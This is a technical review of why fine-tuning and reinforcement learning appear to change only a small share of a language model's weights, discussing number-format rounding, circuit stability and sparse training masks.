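Most developers run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a precision of only two to three decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. As a rule of thumb, an update must exceed about 1/256 of a weight's size, or rounding will leave the stored value unchanged, according to Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*.

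AdamW typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. The table shows how many steps in the same direction it takes to change the stored value of three weights, at Miahi and Belilovsky's learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and at the 5 × 10⁻⁷ used in one of Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments. It assumes that each weight starts exactly on a bfloat16 value.

| Weight (approximate) | Gap to the next value | Movement needed | Steps at 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Steps at 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
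|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0000038 | 0.0000019 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.004 | 0.000031 | 0.000015 | 6 | 31 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 0.000061 | 21 | 123 |

The smallest weight changes after one step at the higher rate, while the largest takes 21 steps. The largest weight's stored value may never change if its updates keep reversing direction. Most weights are large relative to these learning rates. In Qwen3-8B, *AuroraRL* (2026) found that most weights were between 0.001 and 0.1 in size, and most one-step updates were between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶.

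Updates too small to change a 16-bit weight can still accumulate, because training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights in 32 bits, applies the updates to that copy, and rounds it to 16 bits whenever the model runs. Once the updates add up to enough, the 16-bit weight changes too. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured both copies while training a 30-billion-parameter model. In an average step, about 99.5% of the 32-bit weights changed but only 0.6% of the bfloat16 ones. In a 16-bit format with finer precision, 2.4% changed, and in an 8-bit format 0.07%. The training method was the same in each case, so the number format largely determines how sparse the updates look.

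Two experiments tested this explanation by changing the training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their reinforcement learning at 32-bit precision. The models performed identically, "but without any sparsity in their weight updates". Zhu and colleagues kept the 16-bit format but raised the learning rate, so that more updates were large enough to survive rounding. Most of the sparsity disappeared.

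The sparsity is still real despite the rounding, because a model that runs in bfloat16 uses only the stored values, and the ones that changed must account for all of its new behaviour. But Shenfeld and colleagues' result shows that a model can improve just as much when nearly all its weights change, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to leave most of them unchanged. Counting changes in 32 bits is also a poor measure of how concentrated they are, because it treats a weight that moved by a millionth of its size the same as one that doubled.

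The optimiser also affects the count. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, accept that the sparsity comes from tiny updates combined with rounding. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with AdamW and with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which needed a much higher learning rate:

| | AdamW | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed by more than 10⁻⁵ | 8.7% | 0.01% |
| Effective rank of the change, as a share of the maximum | 88% | 26% |
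| Average score, shorter answers | 55.6% | 55.8% |
| Average score, longer answers | 69.5% | 70.0% |

The effective rank is the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the change, measured by squared size, so it ignores directions that contribute almost nothing. The two optimisers led to similar scores, although AdamW changed hundreds of times as many weights. AdamW probably changed more because it enlarges the updates of weights with small gradients, which pushes more of them past the rounding threshold. The experiment shows that neither the size of the sub-network nor its effective rank is a fixed property of the task. It doesn't prove that 0.01% of the weights are enough for the task, because many changes to small weights may fall within the tolerance and go uncounted.

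### Does training on the model's own answers cause the sparsity?

In their original paper, Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on answers that resemble what the model would write anyway. These answers already have a high probability, so the model needs to change less to learn from them. In ordinary SFT, the example answers come from elsewhere and may be very different from the model's own.

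The best evidence for this comes from cases that separate the data from the training method. SFT on correct answers that the model itself had written left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Sparsity therefore doesn't depend on reinforcement learning as such. Two common techniques for keeping a model close to its starting point, a penalty for changing its outputs and a limit on the size of the gradient, had little effect on sparsity. It was 69.8% in the GRPO run with the penalty and 68.8% in the run without it.

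These comparisons don't rule out the learning rate as a cause. Large updates can destabilise reinforcement learning, so developers usually choose a lower learning rate for it than for SFT. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made it unstable. Released models also differ in how long they trained. A better test would hold the learning rate, number of steps and number format constant and change only who wrote the answers.

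Miahi and Belilovsky ran a narrower test of this kind. They trained the model on answers written by a version of itself from up to 31 steps earlier. Each step still left more than 98.5% of the stored weights unchanged. But a slightly older version of a model writes much the same answers, so this is weak evidence about training on data from a different source.

The two explanations may be compatible. *Do We Need Adam?* compared AdamW's running average of past gradients with each new gradient. Their cosine similarity was 0.997 in SFT, meaning they pointed in almost the same direction, but −0.007 in reinforcement learning, meaning they were unrelated. Steps in a consistent direction add up and eventually change the stored value, while steps in unrelated directions partly cancel. Training on the model's own answers could therefore keep the total movement of most weights small, and rounding would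 then hide it. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that rounding amplifies the sparsity but can't be its only cause, because small updates would otherwise build up in the 32-bit copy and change many more stored values.

### Do separate runs change the same weights?

If reinforcement learning always changed the same weights in a given model, a developer could reuse the mask from one run in the next. To measure the overlap between two runs, Mukherjee and colleagues calculated what share of the first run's changed weights the second run also changed. By chance alone, this share would equal the fraction of all weights that the second run changed.

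| What differed between the runs | Share of run 1's changes also in run 2 (chance) | Share of run 2's changes also in run 1 (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Training data | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
| Seed, data and method (DPO and PRIME) | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

All of these overlaps are well above chance but far from complete. When only the seed differed, the overlap was 38% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. For the rows that NeFT selected from two samples of translation data, it was 60–66%. The comparison is rough because NeFT selected whole rows, and single weights are likely to vary more from run to run. The two runs that differed only in seed also changed 36.7% of the weights, more than any of the ten released models.

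Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in five models trained from the same starting point with different data and methods. In one layer, the intersection over union of the changed weights was 0.55–0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with the 0.37–0.47 expected by chance.

The chance figures hold only if every weight is equally likely to change, but rounding makes small weights much more likely to change. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that reinforcement learning changes small weights more often than chance would predict. Two runs could therefore overlap just because the same weights are small in both, even if these weights have no special role in the task. A better control would compare each run with randomly chosen weights of similar sizes.

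Even when two runs change the same weights, they may change them in different ways. Wu and colleagues compared the changes from separate reinforcement learning runs, layer by layer, and found that they were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity close to zero. In one pair of 7-billion-parameter models, the weights that both runs changed made up 11.5% of the model, compared with about 3.3% expected by chance. But the runs moved nearly half of these shared weights (5.6% of the model) in opposite directions, about as many as if each direction were random.

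The changes sometimes agree. For a mathematics model and a programming model with 1.5 billion weights each, the weights that changed in both made up 18.5% of the total, and only about a tenth of these changed in opposite directions.

Wu and colleagues studied these differences because they wanted to merge models by averaging their weights. Averaging two 7-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning gave 82.4% on school mathematics problems, below the 89.1% average of the two originals. Averaging two SFT models gave 94.2%, above their average of 86.5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that separate reinforcement learning runs find different and incompatible "shortcuts" to the same skill. Opposing changes can't be the whole explanation, because merging the mathematics and programming models also worked badly. The merged model solved 15.2% of one set of programming problems, while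 the original programming model solved 36.6%.

### What happens when only the changed weights are trained again?

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the changed weights are enough on their own. Like Ansell and colleagues, they trained the model twice, but their mask for the second run included every weight that the first run had changed. Both runs used the same data, settings and number of steps. They ran this test once with DPO and once with PRIME.

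| | DPO | PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, all weights trained | 40.3% | 69.8% |
| Average score, only the mask trained | 41.9% | 72.2% |
| Weights that match between the two models, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | 94.0% | 90.5% |

The masked runs scored 1.6 and 2.4 points higher. The PRIME scores come from a test with 500 mathematics problems, so the 2.4-point gain is 12 more correct answers. The published results have no error bars, and differences this small could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that training only the mask worked about as well as training everything.

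Most of the agreement between the weights is automatic, so it is less impressive than it looks. The mask excludes weights that ended the full run at their original values, and the masked run keeps them at those values. If the full DPO run left 81.4% of the weights unchanged, as in the released Tulu model, those weights are certain to match. The other matches make up 12.6 of the remaining 18.6 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the weights that were free to change reached the same value in both runs. For PRIME, the same calculation with the released model's sparsity gives 59%.

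Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the two models are 100% identical at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. Interpreting this requires knowing how closely the fully trained model matches its own starting point at the same tolerance. The appendix reports this comparison only up to a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, where the released DPO model already matches its starting point in 81.4% of weights and the KTO model in 96.0%. These shares can only be higher at 10⁻⁴. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a weight would typically need at least 200 steps in the same direction to move by 10⁻⁴. If neither run moved any weight by more than half the tolerance, the two models would count as identical even if the runs had moved every weight in opposite directions.

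The claim does give some information about larger weights. Above about 0.016, neighbouring bfloat16 values are more than 10⁻⁴ apart, so the two models must store exactly the same values there. But these are also the weights that rounding is most likely to leave unchanged.

The experiment shows that the model can reach the same score without changing the weights outside the mask. Rounding makes this less surprising. In a PRIME run, 72% of the weights showed no change at any checkpoint, and another 8% changed but later returned to their original values. Freezing weights whose stored values would have stayed the same anyway has almost no effect on what the model computes. The second run therefore nearly repeats the first, so we should expect similar scores and weights.

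The experiment didn't train randomly chosen weights for comparison, so it can't show that the selected weights are better suited to the task than others. That comparison matters because *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) found that training a random 1% of the weights matched full reinforcement learning in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

The method also doesn't save any work on a first run, because the developer has to finish training all the weights before making the mask. It could save work later if a mask from one run also worked in another. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest finding a mask with a method that needs less compute, such as DPO, and reusing part of it with one that needs more, such as PPO. In their comparison of DPO and PRIME, however, only a third of the weights that PRIME changed were among those that DPO changed. Their retraining experiments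 used each mask only with the data and method that had produced it, so they don't show whether a mask would work with other data or another method.

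## Do the neurons that matter stay the same while the model trains?

A developer who chooses a mask before training assumes that the neurons that matter for the task will stay the same during training. If fine-tuning mostly strengthens mechanisms the model already has, the neurons that matter beforehand are sensible ones to train. If fine-tuning makes the model use other parts of the network for the task, the mask freezes weights that full training would have changed. There is evidence for both, though most of it concerns attention heads and whole weight matrices, not single neurons.

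### Evidence that training strengthens existing circuits

The best evidence for strengthening comes from Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They studied entity tracking, the ability to remember which object is where. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes (for example, "The apple is in Box F") and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Random guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

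They patched one connection at a time and found a circuit made up of 72 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-7B. To test it, they replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output and left the MLPs intact. They then repeated the test with the same 72 heads on three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, only the 72 heads |
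|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The original 72 heads recover 88–97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while random sets of 72 heads score about zero. The heads also keep their roles in passing along the position of the right object. When Prakash and colleagues copied these heads' activations from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B, Llama-7B got better at the task.

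The 88% figure is less impressive than it looks, because Llama-7B already had most of that accuracy before the arithmetic training. The training raised the whole model's accuracy by 16 points, but it raised the accuracy of the 72 heads alone by only 6 or 7. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, which included roughly all of the original 72. A mask made from the original circuit would therefore have frozen about 100 heads that the trained models use. Nobody trained these models on entity tracking, and they improved at it as a side effect of learning arithmetic.

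Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small on the task itself, using sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", where the right answer is "Rebecca". They searched for the circuit again at seven points over 100 epochs (passes through the data) and found three kinds of change. Heads already in the circuit performed their functions more strongly, and new heads joined the circuit and performed the same functions as existing ones. Some backup heads, which normally take over only when the main heads fail, also began to act as main heads.

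The circuit grew from 1.92% of the model after one epoch to 2.68% after 100, but the new heads contributed little. Chhabra and colleagues measured the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. The new heads accounted for 2.2 of the 11.5-point gap after three epochs, and for 0.4 of the 26.7-point gap after 100. Almost all the improvement therefore came from heads that were in the circuit from the start. Training the model to give wrong answers also worked mainly by altering these heads, and retraining it on correct answers restored their original roles.

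These findings led to a training method. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) find the token at which a wrong solution to a mathematics problem first differs from a right one. They then learn which attention heads and MLP neurons make the right token more likely when their outputs are doubled, and train only those.

| Model | Original accuracy | Only located parts trained | Share of parts trained | Same training, no mask |
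|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 0.17% | 87.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 1.59% | 53.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 0.44% | 78.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 0.25% | 80.6% |

Training only the parts chosen beforehand produced most of the gain. But with a cruder method of finding the decisive token, Gemma-2-2B reached only 44.0% with the mask, compared with 50.2% without it. Training lasted only 50 steps, so the mechanism had little time to shift to other parts of the model. The experiment also had no control using randomly chosen parts, so other parts might also have worked.

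### When the model starts out bad at the task

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that the earlier studies used tasks the models could already do, or training data unrelated to the task. GPT-2, for example, gets about 98% of the sentences about Mark and Rebecca right without fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues instead trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on five kinds of mathematics problem where its initial accuracy was 16–40%. Between checkpoints, they counted how many nodes and edges entered or left the circuit, as a share of the number in the first circuit. Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes, so they conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes the connections between parts already in use.

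Some of this difference may come from how they define a circuit. They keep the 5% of edges with the highest scores, and a node generally stays in a circuit as long as one of its edges does. A head could therefore swap most of its edges for others and still count as unchanged.

Wang and colleagues also gave a higher LoRA rank to the five layers whose edges had changed most. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, the model scored 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. On number sequences, the scores were 92.2% and 81.7%. To find these layers, they had to compare circuits from before and after a first training run. The result supports giving more capacity to the layers that training changes most, which may be outside the original circuit.

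### Stable heads, changes in other weights

Even if the same attention heads perform a task before and after training, the weights that changed may be elsewhere in the model. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B". In three models, resetting eight attention heads to the values they had without the hint reversed 69–92% of these switches. The base models already had such heads and followed hints in plain text before any assistant training.

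Gupta and colleagues copied the base models' query and output weights for these heads into the finished assistants. The assistants followed hints about as often as before, so the difference between the two versions isn't in those weights. In two other models, reinforcement learning made hints more effective. The researchers swapped attention patterns between the versions from before and after this stage, in six layers below the heads that read the hint, and this transferred 61–73% of the difference. Training apparently changed how strongly the model used the heads by altering the computation in earlier layers.

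Training only the eight heads would target a stable mechanism but freeze the layers through which full training adjusted it. That might still work, since a model can often learn a task by changing different weights than full fine-tuning would. The findings apply mainly to multiple-choice questions, and the same heads play only a modest part when models write free-form answers.

### Three measures of a changing circuit

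In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues followed circuits through SFT and then tested whether the initial circuit was a good guide to what to train. They used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with tasks drawn from 15 datasets. Their loss gave equal weight to the target task and to retained abilities, usually represented by OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. They located and trained whole components: the query, key, value and output matrices of each attention head, and the up and down projections of each MLP.

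Their first metric starts from the causal effect of patching the connection from component i to component j:

effect(i → j) = |output with the connection patched − normal output|

Circuit distance adds up the changes in these effects:

circuit distance = sum over all connections of |effect before − effect after|

The table applies this to a made-up network with three connections and two possible outcomes of training.

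| Connection | Before | After, if the work moves | After, if every effect doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| B → C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A → D | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Circuit distance | | 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.65 | 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.80 |

In the first outcome, B replaces A as the main input to C. In the second, every connection keeps its relative importance, but the circuit distance is larger than in the first. A large distance can therefore mean that training strengthened the existing circuit, which is the opposite of migration. The GPT-2 circuit of Chhabra and colleagues would probably score a large distance even though the same heads carried out nearly all of the task. Chen and colleagues divide by the largest range of effects to make tasks comparable, but this would solve the problem only if they calculated that range separately for each checkpoint.

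Circuit stability compares the circuits found with two random fifths of the data:

circuit stability = average of ρ(effects from sample 1, effects from sample 2)

The symbol ρ stands for Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the connections are in the same order in both samples and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Chen and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign that the model has not yet developed a stable way of doing the task.

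Circuit conflict measures how far the target task and the retained abilities compete for the same components. Chen and colleagues turn each circuit into a logical formula made of clauses and combine the two:

circuit conflict = smallest number of clauses in (target formula AND retained formula) that cannot all hold

Counting shared components would be simpler but would overstate the conflict. If either of two components is enough for the target task, and the retained task needs the first, the target task can use the second. The tasks conflict when neither has an alternative to a component they share. The metric assumes that sharing a component is harmful, although two similar tasks might both benefit from the same change to it.

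### What moved during training

The table gives results for six tasks in Mistral-7B, with distances in units of 0.00001. Induction means continuing a repeated pattern, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

| Target task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | 1.89 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
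| Arithmetic | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Induction | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Facts (FEVER) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Sentiment | 1.12 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gendered pronouns | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Attention components moved more than MLP components in every task except gendered pronouns. Chen and colleagues link this to attention handling skills, such as induction, while MLPs store factual knowledge. They conclude that skills move during training while knowledge mostly stays in place.

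The gap between attention and MLPs may be partly an artefact. The study defines 128 attention components but only two MLP components in each layer of Mistral-7B, so the attention distance adds up many more connections. The published description includes no correction for this. The attention rankings also varied more from sample to sample, so more of the attention distance may be noise. Measuring the distance between two searches at the same checkpoint would show how much is noise, but the study doesn't report this.

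Circuits still moved when Chen and colleagues kept only questions that Mistral-7B already answered correctly, with an attention distance of 0.80–1.06 across three tasks. But accuracy on these questions fell by 3–7 points during training, so some of the movement may have been damage rather than a shift to an equally good mechanism.

The amount of data made little difference to the attention distance, which was 1.57 with 500 examples of the task about Mark and Rebecca and 1.50 with 100,000. The number of other tasks in the training mix mattered more. For induction, the distance rose from 1.43 with no other tasks to 1.85 with ten. The best mask for a task may therefore depend on which other tasks the developer wants to preserve.

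Reinforcement learning may disturb circuits less than SFT does. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. About 52% of the attention heads in the original circuit were still in the circuit after SFT, compared with 68% after reinforcement learning. These circuits are so large that chance would produce overlaps of 46% and 51%. The SFT figure is barely above chance, which could mean that SFT replaced most of the circuit or that the search finds different heads each time. The paper also describes the reinforcement learning model as a continuation of the SFT model, so some heads that SFT had removed would have had to return for the overlap to rise from 52% to 68%. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) similarly reports far fewer new heads after GRPO than after SFT in a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model.

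### Training 800 located components

Chen and colleagues next compared three ways of training Mistral-7B on five target tasks. They trained all the weights, only the 800 components in the initial circuit (about a fifth of the total), or 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP components.

Training only the located components gave higher accuracy and less circuit conflict than full fine-tuning, but it had no substantial advantage over training random components. Chen and colleagues suggest that updating fewer weights makes it easier to balance the two tasks, regardless of which weights are updated.

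They attribute the lack of an advantage to migration, which would leave some of the components that matter later outside the mask. But a frozen component still affects the model's output, and its causal effect can grow as the trained components around it change. Another explanation is that training any of many different fifths of the model is enough for these tasks, so the choice of components would make little difference even if the circuit hadn't moved. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

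It is also somewhat unclear what the arithmetic runs tested. According to the study's main text, accuracy on the target task never exceeded its starting level. But an appendix lists arithmetic among the tasks on which the model started below 40%, and reports a gain of 33 points. If the main text is right, the runs tested how well each method avoids damage, not how well it teaches a skill.

### Does it depend on whether the task is knowledge or skill?

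Studies of unlearning, which trains a model to lose an ability or knowledge, often report that training located components works much better than training random ones. Chen and colleagues think this is because most of these studies remove knowledge, which is stored in the MLPs, and these change slowly during training. To test this, they made Mistral-7B unlearn either hazardous biology knowledge or induction. They measured forgetting as 1 minus accuracy on the task the model should lose, and retained accuracy as the model's score on OpenBookQA.

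| To be unlearned | Components trained | Forgetting | Retained accuracy | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge | All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| | Located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| | Located | 0.955 | 0.367 | 1.56 | 1.11 |

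The results lean toward what Chen and colleagues predict. Training the located components gave forgetting scores 2.0 points higher than training random ones for biology and 0.3 points higher for induction, and the biology circuit moved less. The biology questions have four options, so a model guessing at random would score about 0.75 on forgetting. The located version scored 1.4 points below that level, and the random version scored 3.4 points below it.

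This is still weak evidence for a general divide between knowledge and skill, because it rests on one task of each kind and the tasks differ in many other ways. Forgetting of induction was already above 95% with random components, so located ones could not do much better. Chen and colleagues state that results varied little across five random seeds, but they don't give the intervals for this table. In a separate set of runs without retained tasks, accuracy on induction under full fine-tuning rose from 0.38 to 0.79 from one epoch to the next, so a two-point gap could depend on when training stopped.

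For induction, using a mask mattered far more than the choice of components. Either mask improved forgetting by about 8 points over full fine-tuning. For biology, full fine-tuning led to the least forgetting but the most retention, so training only the located components was not better overall.

### Larger circuits and circuits from the trained model

Chen and colleagues report that localisation beats random choice once the circuit is large enough. They varied its size on the arithmetic task from 500 to 4,000 components and found the best results at 3,000–3,500. They interpret this as a sign that larger circuits include components that become important only later in training. But they acknowledge that training this many components, nearly 80% of the total, is close to full fine-tuning.

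The differences are also small. Across all sizes, accuracy was 71–76% with located components and 72–75% with random ones. It stayed in this range even at 4,000 components, where the mask covers almost the whole model. If the smaller masks beat full fine-tuning because they froze most of the model, accuracy should have dropped as the masks grew.

Chen and colleagues first trained all the weights on arithmetic and found the circuit in the resulting model. They then went back to the original model and trained only the components in that circuit. Accuracy on both arithmetic and the retained task was clearly higher than when they trained the initial circuit. This is consistent with the good results of NeFT, which also uses a finished training run to choose what to train, but Chen and colleagues tested the idea on only one task. The approach also requires training the model twice, which the same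 group's later method tries to avoid by predicting the final circuit.

Gradients may already contain some information about where a circuit will move. On arithmetic, the circuit distance was 1.27 when Chen and colleagues located components with attribution patching, which uses gradients, and 1.55 when they learned a mask over the connections. Attribution patching didn't lead to better accuracy than the mask on arithmetic (73% compared with 74%), but it did on gendered pronouns (91% compared with 84%).

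### From components to single neurons

An MLP component contains thousands of neurons. In Mistral-7B, an up projection has 14,336 rows, one for each hidden unit, and about 59 million weights, while one head's query matrix has about half a million. If training moves a computation from one hidden unit to another in the same layer, the circuit distance may hardly change, because both units belong to the same components. So even though MLP components move little, the neurons within them may not.

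In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked every neuron by the size of its output, weighted by the router's score for its expert. During pre-training, the ranking of experts was fairly stable while the ranking of neurons kept changing, with a median correlation of 0.84–0.94 between neighbouring checkpoints.

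Neuron scores were also mostly stable after pre-training. The median correlation between scores at neighbouring post-training checkpoints was 0.997–0.998, although it was as low as 0.85 between the base model and SFT, the step at which a developer would most often apply a mask. This is the most favourable evidence for choosing neurons in advance, but the scores measure how active a neuron is, not whether the task depends on it. Gao and colleagues' hallucination probes also worked on base models, but activations there differed in size, so the same cut-off was unreliable.

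Short lists of neurons look much less stable. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) selected the 0.1% of hidden units that best separated two sets of prompts in the base and instruction-tuned versions of two small models. Only 8–29% of the selected units were the same in both versions of a model. Some change is normal even without training. When Zhou and colleagues selected the top 1% of neurons in one model using two samples of text from the same domain, the two lists overlapped by 51–68%.

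The rankings of all neurons before and after training can be highly correlated even if the top neurons have all changed. In a model with 350,000 neurons, a mask of the top 0.1% contains 350. If these swapped places with the next 350 during training, the mask would contain none of the new top 350, but the correlation between the old and new rankings would still round to 1.000.

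## Can the right sub-network be chosen before training?

If the most important neurons change during training, a mask made from the original model may leave some of them out. A developer can accept that risk, try to predict the change, or reselect the neurons during training. Accepting the risk takes the least work, because the mask can be computed from just the original weights or a few gradients.

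### Fisher masks

Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021), in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, ranked individual weights by their Fisher information, which measures how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions. For a weight w, they computed

F = average over inputs x of the sum over answers y of p(y | x) × (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂w)²

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y. If w changes by a small amount δ, the model's output probabilities shift by about ½ × F × δ². This shift is in units of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

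Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, and the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to one weight are 0.1 and −0.4. The weight's Fisher information is then F = 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.04. This calculation doesn't use the right answer, but a faster version, the empirical Fisher, squares only the gradient for the right answer, which gives 0.01 if that answer is "yes" and 0.16 if it is "no". The two versions led to similar results.

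Sung and colleagues put the weights with the largest F in the mask and kept the mask fixed throughout training, for more than 100,000 steps in some experiments. They tested the method on BERT-large, a 2018 language model with 330 million weights, using the GLUE collection of language-understanding tasks. Training 0.5% of the weights matched full fine-tuning. An image classifier that started from random weights needed a larger mask, which suggests that small masks work partly because of pre-training.

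They aimed to save storage and reduce communication between machines, not to find where a model performs a task. Fisher information can be high for weights that affect almost any prediction, as well as for weights specific to the task. Panigrahi and colleagues found that Fisher masks made poor grafts. The two results are compatible because a graft can't adapt the way trained weights can.

More recent evidence comes from *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026). Fisher masks made before training kept a large share of the improvement from full training, both in reinforcement learning and in on-policy distillation, where a teacher model guides a student model on the student's own answers. The weights with the highest Fisher scores at the start largely kept high scores as training continued. This supports fixing a mask in advance, though according to the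 paper, this needs testing on more tasks and longer runs.

The same paper suggests why so many weights have low scores. If changing a weight raises the logits of all the likely next tokens by similar amounts, their probabilities hardly change, so F is small. A model that trains on its own answers mostly sees tokens it already considers likely, so these weights also get small gradients on average.

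### Taking the largest weights of every neuron

*NeuroAda* uses no task data to choose weights. For each row of each weight matrix W, the method selects the k weights with the largest absolute values. It freezes W and trains a correction Δ, which starts at zero and can change only at the selected positions:

output = W × input + Δ × input

After training, the developer adds Δ to W, so the finished model runs at its original speed. In Llama-7B, 0.02% of the weights are trainable when k = 1, and 0.4% when k = 20. Because the software stores only the selected entries, this approach used up to 60% less memory than a gradient mask on Llama-3-8B. In one speed test, it processed 16.6 training examples per second, while the mask processed 1.1.

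The most informative experiment trained the smallest weights in each row, those with the largest gradients, or random ones, instead of the largest weights. The learning rate was tuned separately for each rule. Averaged over a range of values of k, every rule's accuracy was within 77.7–79.2% on common-sense questions and 35.9–36.5% on school mathematics. So it hardly mattered which of a neuron's weights the method trained, as long as it trained some in every neuron.

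Accuracy also rose when training involved more neurons, and *NeuroAda* concludes that involving every neuron is probably necessary for good results. But if each neuron had the same number of trainable weights, involving more neurons also meant training more weights, which could explain the improvement. The method spreads training across the network instead of localising it, and it still did better than LoRA on both kinds of task in Llama-7B.

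Other researchers prefer small weights to large ones. GalloP, the method in *Super-Tuning* (2026), selects weights that are small in the original model but have large gradients on the new task. If *NeuroAda*'s comparison holds more widely, both rules could work without finding the right sub-network.

### Forecasting where reinforcement learning makes changes

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues argue that the original weights largely determine where reinforcement learning makes visible changes. They use singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from largest to smallest. Keeping only the k largest patterns gives an approximation of the matrix:

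Wₖ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ

Here each u and v is a vector, and σ is the size of the pattern they form. A weight is "principal" if its entry in Wₖ is among the largest in absolute value. Earlier research found that disturbing these weights sharply reduces a model's ability to reason.

According to Zhu and colleagues, each step of reinforcement learning can change the model's outputs only a little, so training tends to change weights that affect the outputs less. Their measurements fit this explanation: the weights that changed included fewer principal weights and more small weights than chance would predict. Many of the principal weights that did change were also small. Principal weights also changed less often than chance would predict in models trained to use tools and in models trained on human preferences.

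The pattern also formed early. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rows and columns with the most changed weights after 240 steps still had the most after 1,200, although more weights had changed overall. A short run might therefore be enough to identify them.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the original weights cause the pattern by rotating some attention matrices in Qwen3-4B and reordering the heads in one layer, without changing the layers' outputs. In these layers, the positions of the weights that reinforcement learning changed overlapped with those from an ordinary run only at chance level. The overlap stayed high in the untouched layers.

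This rules out the idea that training favours fixed positions in a matrix regardless of what is stored there. It is weaker evidence for their explanation, because reordering the heads moves every weight in them to a new position, so the overlap would fall even if training changed exactly the same weights. Rotation also changes the size of individual weights, and rounding makes small weights more likely to show a change.

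A more practical test is to train a model with a mask made from this forecast. Zhu and colleagues made several masks from the original weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and trained the model with each one. The table gives the model's average score with each mask on four sets of competition mathematics problems. The percentages count only the weights in the attention and MLP matrices.

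| Weights trained | Share trained | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
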